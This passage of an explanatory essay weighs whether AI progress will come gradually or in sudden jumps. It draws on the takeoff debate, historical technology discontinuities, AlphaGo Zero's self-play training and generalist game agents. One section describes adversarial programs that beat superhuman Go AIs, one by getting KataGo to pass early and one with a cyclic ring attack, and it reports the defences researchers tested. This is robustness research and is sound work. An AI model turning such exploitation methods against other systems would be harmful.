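This leads to a very different prediction, that AI just below human level should already be transforming the economy. Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at the present rate output takes roughly 25 years to double.

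Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different for AI, since developers are aiming for generality and evolution did not select for it. But he called the rest of the case an argument from ignorance. He argued that showing evolution selected for other things doesn't show that AI will improve smoothly, and that a small change to an ape's brain opened up thousands of new tasks. He also thought that regulation would keep weaker AI systems from having much effect on world output.

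Language models fit Christiano's prediction better on one point. Many people found them useful while they still had obvious gaps, including poor long-term memory, whereas chimpanzees cannot do office work. Christiano's prediction about output has not been tested yet. Yudkowsky can reply that language models reached a shallow kind of generality by learning from enormous amounts of data, and that a deeper kind could still arrive suddenly.

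### Ngo's examination of Christiano's reply

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two questions. Would simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, make them much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to their AI systems? Ngo gave a 50% chance that the answer to the first is yes, and 30% for the second. Christiano's argument holds only if both answers are yes, which has a 15% chance if they are independent. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress, because the argument covers a small part of what matters.

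On the first question, Ngo considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He thought the most likely, at 45%, was that evolution did not select for it directly. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and the speaker may lie. This fits Christiano's account, though Ngo noted that other kinds of cooperation overcame such obstacles by starting among relatives. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture isn't very useful to an animal whose other mental skills are weak, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for such an animal to acquire. Either of the last two reasons would support the idea of a threshold.

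Kevin Laland and Hannah Lewis's work on copying shows why culture might suddenly become useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first failure comes on average at learner number

1 / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.5, the skill fails at the second learner. At 0.9 it fails at the tenth, at 0.95 at the twentieth and at 0.99 at the hundredth. A slight improvement therefore matters much more to an animal that already copies well. However, the formula describes only one skill, and some skills are easier to copy than others. A species that was slowly getting better at copying would pick up the easy ones long before the hard ones, as McMurray's simulated child did with words, so its overall gain would be more gradual.

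On the second question, Ngo recalled that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a network's goal and training method, but its inner workings come from training rather than design. If developers train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, they may miss something important, as evolution did. An AI system just below human level could then lack one simple ingredient and improve abruptly when someone added it.

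The comparison with evolution is limited, though, because researchers test their systems for usefulness and keep the ones that do better, even though their field can overlook an idea for a decade. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Ngo's examples show that developers can be slow to find improvements, but not that they select for the wrong thing.

### Thresholds in the 2025 book

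Yudkowsky returned to the example of chimpanzees in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares of MIRI. Their online supplement *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares the human threshold to nuclear fission. If a pile of uranium starts with a million neutrons and each leads to an average of 0.99 new ones, about 43 are left after a thousand rounds. If the average is 1.01, there are 21 billion. Adding a little more uranium is enough to raise the average from 0.99 to 1.01, and the underlying physics stays the same.

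Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain why smooth progress is not reassuring. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially, and a threshold could lie anywhere on that curve. They don't claim to know where. Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research.

Size alone now looks unlikely to explain a sudden gain in intelligence. By the supplement's figures, GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is ten times higher than GPT-3's count. These models improved a great deal, but none differed from its predecessor as much as humans do from apes. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede part of the point about culture. Language and science may have been thresholds for humans, but they need not be for AI, because AI systems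 had some knowledge of both from the start.

The remaining argument is a warning that some unknown threshold may exist. This is reasonable but hard to test, because steady progress up to any date is consistent with it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their main claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on how fast it arrives. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one could leave little time to react.

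### Jumps in past technologies

Human evolution is a single case, but the history of technology offers many. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. It counted a discontinuity as large if it equalled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and as robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones.

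| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
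| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Image recognition, the only AI trend in the study besides chess, had no jump of more than ten years either.

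Nuclear weapons show how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equals about three million years of progress if explosives gain a fixed amount of power each year, but about 5,600 years if their power doubles every 500 years, as those figures imply. The second result is close to AI Impacts' own estimate of 7,000 years. The jump is enormous by either method, but most cases are less clear.

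The flight of 1919 is more relevant to the argument about thresholds. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, so ships held the speed record for the crossing. The first aircraft with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement in aircraft speed all at once. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

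AI could improve in the same way if it lacked one requirement for some valuable job while its other skills kept growing. But Grace notes that such a jump needn't be a surprise. Anyone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted that rockets would soon be fast enough to cross an ocean, and that weapons would then cross it far faster than any aeroplane.

### Limits of the study

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate of jumps it found suggests an upper limit for similar technologies rather than a typical rate. Much of the old data is unreliable. The researchers also had to judge which curve each trend was following, and that judgment can determine the result. For example, the *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had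 been accelerating along the steeper curve that fits Royal Navy ships.

Many of the jumps were in things that nobody particularly needed. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. Across the study, trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, though they were far more powerful for their weight. This gives some support to Christiano's claim that sudden changes happen mostly in qualities that people aren't trying to improve. However, Grace lists that claim as still to be checked, and the speed of messages across the Atlantic also jumped, although people certainly wanted to improve it.

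Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends in which progress sharply changed speed, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

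### Reasons to expect a jump near human level

The group's doubts about a jump around AGI come from a review in February 2018, two years before the historical study was finished. Grace (2018) introduced the review in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and suspected that its list of arguments was incomplete.

One argument is that if a brain three times larger accounts for the difference between chimpanzees and people, more computing power might bring similarly outsized gains in AI. AI Impacts answered that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would notice and would already be using as much as they could afford by the time their systems approached human level, leaving no easy improvement to make. The growth of language models since then supports this, because developers have increased computing power at every stage.

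Another argument for sudden gains is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, which someone could find in a single step, improving AI enormously at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. To be persuaded, the group wanted strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

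Some technologies also "start high": their first working version already has a great deal of some quality. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and no smaller ones led up to it. Similarly, the first general AI might be powerful from the beginning. One objection is that any important ability should show up in some older, broader measure. AI Impacts also pointed out that humans are a general intelligence that is far from the best possible.

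The group's later findings weaken this reply a little. The aeroplane and the telegraph did perform well from the start on an older measure that people cared about, the time it takes to cross the Atlantic. According to the 2018 review, cases like these would make the argument more convincing, but a few of them don't establish that valuable technologies usually behave this way.

The review also considered thresholds in value, using an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who could reach only 100 would know how much they could gain and spend heavily to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much faster than its predecessors, but it would also cost far more to make, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. This argument holds only if people know where the threshold is, and Yudkowsky and Soares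 say that nobody does in the case of AI.

AI Impacts also doubted arguments for sudden gains based on uneven skills or on AI speeding up AI research. It did not investigate whether the game-playing program AlphaZero was itself a discontinuity.

### How much the base rate should count

The 2018 review relied on the base rate of large jumps in technology generally, which it called extremely low. By 2020 Grace had concluded that such jumps were more common than that, though still not very common.

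How common large jumps are depends on how they are counted. About a third of the trends AI Impacts chose had at least one large, robust jump. In an average trend, the chance of one was about 0.1% a year, or 2% over twenty years. But 14% of all progress came in such jumps, and this is the most relevant of the three figures for whether AI will reach human level in a single jump. Because of how the trends were chosen, 14% is probably too high for technology in general, but it is still too large to ignore.

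Every technology differs from the others in some way, so a difference in AI should change the estimate only if it tends to go with jumps. Nuclear weapons had several features that plausibly do, including a new source of energy, a sudden and massive investment, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. Suppose some feature of AI were five times as common where progress came in a jump as where it did not. That would raise the chance of a jump from the base rate of 14% to about 45%. Nobody in this debate has measured such a ratio, so the calculation shows only how much one such feature could change the estimate.

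Ngo suggests that AI's direct dependence on computing power, which has been getting exponentially cheaper, might qualify. If new ideas and computing power can replace each other, steady growth in computing will smooth out irregular progress in ideas. If each makes the other more effective, an idea that arrives late will be combined with far more computing power and could cause a larger jump. Ngo leans towards the second possibility and proposes comparing AI with fields that depend on a similar resource, such as cheap DNA sequencing, instead of with technology as a whole.

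Ships and bridges are a poor match for AI in this respect, and so are apes, for the reasons Hanson and Christiano give. Alexander says people in the debate play "reference class tennis", answering one precedent with another, and he was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. The base rate is still the better starting point, because it comes from many cases and the ape argument comes from one. But it supports only a moderate presumption against a jump. Even Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress in this debate, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

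## AlphaGo Zero: superhuman at one game after three days

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. People have played the game for thousands of years. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that began by placing stones at random and far surpassed the best human players within three days of training.

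AlphaGo Zero fits the second premise of the argument from infancy better than infants do, because it started with no skill and improved only through small corrections. It still became superhuman at Go in three days, so small corrections need not mean slow progress.

### Learning from its own games

DeepMind's earlier Go programs first learned from games between humans, but AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by *self-play*, in which a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method, which combines a neural network with a search.

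The network takes in the board and its recent history and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, estimates the result as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The network's settings are random at first, so both outputs start out useless.

The search looks ahead from the current position. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the running averages for the moves that led there. At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

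Q + k × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and the constant k controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves to which the network gave a high probability and moves that the search has rarely tried.

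Suppose k is 1 and there are only two legal moves. The network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A 15 times, with an average result of 0.1, and B once, with a result of 0.3. A now scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/16 = 0.325 and B scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.5, so the next simulation follows B. If B's results stay high, the search will try it far more often than A, and the program will probably play it, even though the network gave it a probability of only 0.1.

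Training then builds this correction into the network. The program turns the number of tries for each move into a second list of probabilities, π, and stores it with z, the final result of the game, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- *(z − v)²* is the error in the predicted result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.64. A prediction of 0.6 would have reduced it to 0.16.
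- *−πᵀ log p* compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. It multiplies the logarithm of each number in p by the matching number in π, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If the search gives three moves 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the network gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the term is about 1.15. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network gave the same probabilities as the search.
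- *c‖θ‖²* is a small penalty on large settings, with c at 0.0001. It discourages the network from memorising the accidents of particular games.

A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better probabilities to learn from. To keep bad updates from making the games worse, the program tested a new version after every 1,000 updates. The new version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only after winning more than 55% of them.

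### Small steps at high speed

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 a second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. Its network went through 700,000 updates in the same period, almost three a second.

Each round improved the program "by a small amount", according to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). Its rating climbed steeply at first and then more slowly, without the wild swings or forgetting that earlier research had suggested. After 36 hours it passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier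 version, 89 games to 11.

Many small improvements can add up to a large difference in playing strength. In Elo ratings, which estimate players' strength from their results, a player who wins 55% of games against another is rated about 35 points higher. The program trained for 40 days was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. About 41 improvements of 35 points each would cover that gap, and the last version would almost never lose to the first.

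Silver and colleagues also examined what the program had learned at different stages of training. After three hours it went greedily for captures, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours it showed some grasp of territory and of which groups could survive, and by 70 hours its games were balanced and complicated. But it learned some things in a strange order. For example, the *ladder*, a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, is one of the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

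The researchers also trained an otherwise identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This bears on Patel's disagreement with Sutton about imitation, because in Go imitation gave the learner a head start and then held it back. The self-taught player could go further because search let it find better moves than the ones it already knew, a method that a child learning to talk doesn't have.

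### Two years on the calendar

| Version | Result | Elo rating | Chips used in play | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's AI chips | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | 4 of Google's AI chips | Yes |
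| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's AI chips | No |

Before October 2015, no program had come close to beating a professional Go player in an even game. Two years later, professionals had no real hope of beating the best program. Although the gains came through a vast number of small updates, the change was fast to people who followed Go.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, writes in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol surprised the public but followed many years of gradual improvement in computer Go. This view has some support. Early self-play programs had reached a weak amateur level, and later ones that used tree search a strong amateur level. DeepMind took its search method from those later programs and its network design from image recognition.

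The ratings fit Ng's account less well. Crazy Stone, an earlier program that DeepMind included in its comparison, was rated about 1,900, more than 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan. Some of that gap came from AlphaGo Fan's 176 chips, but ratings rose another 2,000 points over the next two years while the hardware shrank to a single machine. Ng is also wrong to infer from gradual progress that people will have plenty of time to notice dangerous abilities before they do harm. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, but someone who checked on it once a week would have found a beginner one week and a program far stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol the next.

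### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky responded within days, in a post he later republished as MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. He took the program as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter much more than a system's design, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better. Hanson had also expected AI to depend on many specialised parts from many companies, but one laboratory had built this program from a few simple parts.

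Yudkowsky's remaining reason was speed. His forecast of sudden gains had relied mostly on AI that improves its own design. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, since its programmers had fixed the learning method in advance, yet Go programs still went from human level to far beyond it in two years. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against gains this fast. He accepted that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible, but pointed out that humans had needed centuries to learn the same system.

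Hanson replied that he had never doubted rapid progress in narrow fields. They disagreed about whether one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already has many simple, general tools that are superhuman at something. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression finds patterns in data that nobody could find by eye. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another good tool of this kind. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part, so one more tool is little evidence of how many a general intelligence would need.

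Hanson added that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate predates large language models and now looks far too long, but it doesn't affect his point that success at one task with a simple method cannot show that a simple method is enough for all tasks.

Removing human knowledge from AlphaGo did no harm, which supports part of Yudkowsky's case, but it wasn't the main reason the program got better, which weakens another part. AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and also used hand-designed features. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. So about three-quarters of the improvement came before DeepMind removed the human knowledge.

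The design of the network, however, mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues tested two changes separately. Using a newer type of network added over 600 points, and using one network instead of two to predict moves and results added around 600 more. A gain of 600 points means winning about 32 games for every one lost. This resembles the evidence about architecture that Hanson later said would change his mind, but he was asking about systems with broad abilities, and AlphaGo Zero only plays Go.

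Yudkowsky also suggested a reply Hanson could make, which is that the real world might contain many facts that are hard to learn however fast a machine thinks. This is close to Cegłowski's premise that learning is limited by real time. It is a better objection than the one about tools because it explains why a machine could learn Go quickly but other things slowly. Yudkowsky wanted people to write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it. He has since drawn the slightly more comforting conclusion that if AI can improve quickly without redesigning itself, it might spend some time at useful levels below superintelligence before any runaway growth begins.

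### The same method in chess and shogi

DeepMind next applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Success in chess and shogi was not guaranteed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that Go suits this kind of network unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board, they depend on neighbouring points, and a position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection. In chess, by contrast, a pawn moves only forward, and a queen can cross the board in one move.

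*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the final results for AlphaZero. It passed a leading program in each game: Stockfish in chess after 4 hours, Elmo in shogi after 2 hours and AlphaGo Lee in Go after 30 hours. After full training it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

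The training times are short partly because 5,000 chips generated games at once. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about 2.3 years on one chip, and 30 hours to about 17 years.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, which needed almost no adjustment between games. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, starting each from random settings. The copy that learned chess can't play Go, and nothing it learned about chess helped another copy learn shogi. AlphaZero therefore provides no evidence of transfer, and it fits premise 6 of the argument from infancy, that gains stay on the trained task.

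People have nevertheless cited AlphaZero as a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts doubted that anyone had cared enough about this ability to work hard on it, and a jump would not be surprising if no one had. The group would give the case more weight if researchers had already been trying to improve this ability. It also thought that a single jump, among the many areas in which AI was advancing, would do little to raise the odds of another in any particular area.

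General game-playing systems existed before AlphaZero, but the AlphaZero researchers describe them as comparatively weak. Strength at Go is a better candidate for a sudden jump, because programmers had worked on it for decades. AlphaGo Fan was rated more than 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, which would equal ten years of progress if earlier programs had been gaining about 120 points a year. Calling it a ten-year jump would require knowing the earlier trend and allowing for the extra hardware.

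### What Go provides and infancy does not

AlphaGo Zero started with built-in knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list what they gave it, including the full rules, a scoring method, and the board's shape and symmetries. They write that their approach applies most directly to two-player games in which the players have opposite interests and can both see the full state of the game.

The rules matter most because they give the program a perfect simulator. It can work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, so it can explore 1,600 continuations before choosing a move. Without this search, the 40-day network's rating dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. An infant about to take a step has some expectations about objects and floors, but it can't use them to compute the outcomes of 1,600 different steps.

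Go also provides a clear reward. Every game ends with a winner, which a short program can identify without error. For each position along the way, the search produces move probabilities for the network to learn from. A toddler who reaches the sofa without falling isn't told how good each alternative movement would have been, and much of what toddlers do has no score.

AlphaGo Zero also had an ample supply of trials. Each game starts from the same empty board, uses very little electricity and carries no risk of injury. This allowed AlphaGo Zero to succeed despite very poor *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. After as many games as a human champion plays in a lifetime, it would still have been useless at Go.

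So the program refutes premise 3, about real time, only where these conditions hold. Silver and Hassabis hoped to use similar techniques on other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. DeepMind later predicted the shapes of proteins with great success, but its system learned mainly from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, because nobody had a fast and exact simulator for proteins.

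### Weak opponents that beat superhuman programs

Self-play also left these programs with a weakness that nobody noticed for years. KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program, and it learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it. This *adversary* played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

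The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about passing and trained another adversary, which exposed a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring, and lost a huge number of stones.

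This *cyclic* attack won 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. The adversary otherwise plays Go so badly that ordinary amateurs can beat it. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Elo ratings can't represent this because they place all players on a single scale, which implies that anyone who beats KataGo should easily beat an amateur. That assumption worked well for AlphaGo Zero's match with AlphaGo Master, where the ratings implied about 87 wins in 100 games and AlphaGo Zero won 89. It fails when an opponent deliberately exploits a particular weakness. KataGo is superhuman against people who play normally, but not against a strong player who knows about its weakness involving rings.

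KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the older type caused the weakness. Each defended program then played against a newly trained cyclic adversary. The figure for the December 2023 version of KataGo comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, and the others come from the paper.

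| Defended program | Games won by a new adversary, at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo with cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences. All the defences stopped the attacks they had been trained on or made new ones harder, but none removed the vulnerability. The nine-round version, for example, lost 81% of games to one new adversary at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary found an unrelated vulnerability, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally take back what it needs.

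People can explain the cyclic attack to a novice in a few sentences, and the novice can then defend against rings of any size. The networks learned to handle the rings they had practised on but failed when the shape changed. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. Playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore odd positions, and rings are rare in good play. This fits with the results of Ossmy and colleagues, who trained robots on infants' wandering paths and found that the robots with the most varied practice did best.

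Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone is attacking it. The second would be a form of continual learning. A human champion who lost to the same trick twice would study it, but KataGo's network stays the same however many games it loses, until its developer trains a new one.

Go programs are still much stronger than people when they play without a handicap. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a 2026 match (interview in The Dong-A Ilbo, *Shin Jin-seo rallies to beat KataGo*), but he had a two-stone head start and extra time to think. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers needed the handicap to make the match competitive, and that Shin's own approach to the game owes a great deal to studying AI.

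## Agents trained on many games and simulated worlds

AlphaGo Zero was trained only on Go, so its failure to learn anything else proves little about RL in general. Infants practise many things at once. If that variety makes them versatile, an RL system trained on enough different tasks should become versatile too. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on video games, which offer many kinds of task and automatic scoring.

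DeepMind's first well-known game-playing system, described by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues in 2015, learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so it didn't test whether learning one game helps with another. On 29 of the games it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score, after the equivalent of 38 days of play on each game, compared with about two hours for the tester. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

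### Millions of generated tasks

In 2021, DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where a single network can train on millions of tasks. A program makes each task by combining a landscape, objects, a goal such as standing near a purple sphere, and sometimes other players. The agent receives the goal as input along with what it sees.

Most random tasks teach an agent little because they are either trivial or impossible. The training program therefore tested tasks on the current agent and kept those at which the agent succeeded sometimes but not nearly always. As the agent improved, the program moved on to harder tasks. Each agent in the final generation had trained on about 3.4 million tasks.

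These agents earned some reward on nearly every test task that DeepMind had kept out of training, and the few exceptions were impossible for people too. This is an easy standard to meet, since an agent can earn some reward by reaching its goal for a moment. A second test is more convincing. DeepMind gave the agents 30 minutes of extra training on difficult new tasks, and they adapted quickly, while agents that started from scratch could not learn the tasks at all. The trained agents must have transferred what they learned in earlier practice.

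AdA (Adaptive Agent), from 2023, could learn a new task without extra training. In its version of XLand, objects follow rules that may be hidden from the agent. For example, a pyramid and a sphere might turn into a cube when they touch. The agent gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. The network uses this record of what it saw, what it did and the rewards it received to choose its next actions, while its weights stay fixed. RL had adjusted those weights over a huge number of tasks so that the network would make good use of the record, and this slow learning process produced a much faster one.

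To see how much memory can help, suppose a room contains five objects and only one pair of them makes the cube the agent needs. There are ten possible pairs, and the agent can test one per try. An agent without memory, picking pairs at random, will succeed 1.3 times in 13 tries on average. An agent with memory can avoid pairs that have already failed, so it finds the right pair in 5.5 tries on average. It can then repeat that pair, and will average 8.5 successes in the same 13 tries.

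DeepMind compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks kept out of training. Both improved over repeated tries, and AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as the people did. But the new tasks had the same controls, physics and kinds of rule as the training tasks. AdA had learned to adapt to new tasks in XLand, and DeepMind did not test it on anything as different as an Atari game.

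### Practice in an imagined world

AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because its programmers had given it the rules of Go. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, has to work out for itself how its surroundings behave. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happens.
2. A *world model* compresses each image into a short code. It learns to predict which code and which reward will follow each action.
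3. A second network practises inside the world model. It starts from a stored situation and tries sequences of about 15 actions, with the model predicting the results. RL then makes the more successful actions more likely.

RL methods usually need new settings for each kind of task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. DreamerV3 reduces this problem by replacing large numbers *x* in its predictions with

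sign(*x*) × ln(1 + |*x*|)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. With this and similar adjustments, Hafner and colleagues could use one group of settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots.

The best-known of these tasks was to find a diamond in Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make tools, find and smelt iron, and then dig deep underground. The researchers rewarded 12 steps along the way and made blocks break faster than usual. Every DreamerV3 run found a diamond within 100 million actions, or about 58 days of play at 20 actions a second. No earlier system had managed this without human examples. OpenAI's Minecraft player had first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing.

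However, DreamerV3 started afresh on each task, as AlphaZero did, so its results are no evidence of transfer.

Hafner's team built a world model into the agent, whereas AdA's designers did not. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently general agent must learn one anyway. Their proof covers agents that can pursue any combination of goals up to *n* steps long, and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Suppose an action has a probability *P* of producing some result. The agent's choices then reveal an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

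√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a button opens a door half the time and an agent's δ is 0.2, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.056 when it can handle goals of 201 steps. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to reach, and enough such choices give an estimate of the probability that the button opens the door.

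The result applies to a finite environment that the agent can see completely and whose rules don't change. It explains why breadth within one environment requires real knowledge of that environment, but an agent's model could still be useless in another.

### Language models as game-players

Newer agents get much of their breadth from text. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on the company's Gemini language model. It plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its training included recordings of people playing, with descriptions of what they were doing.

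DeepMind's first SIMA agent completed 31% of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in games it hadn't been trained on, such as the Viking survival game *ASKA*. DeepMind then let it practise in new games while Gemini set the tasks and judged the attempts, and it learned to do things it had failed at before. It still had trouble with long tasks and remembered only a short stretch of play.

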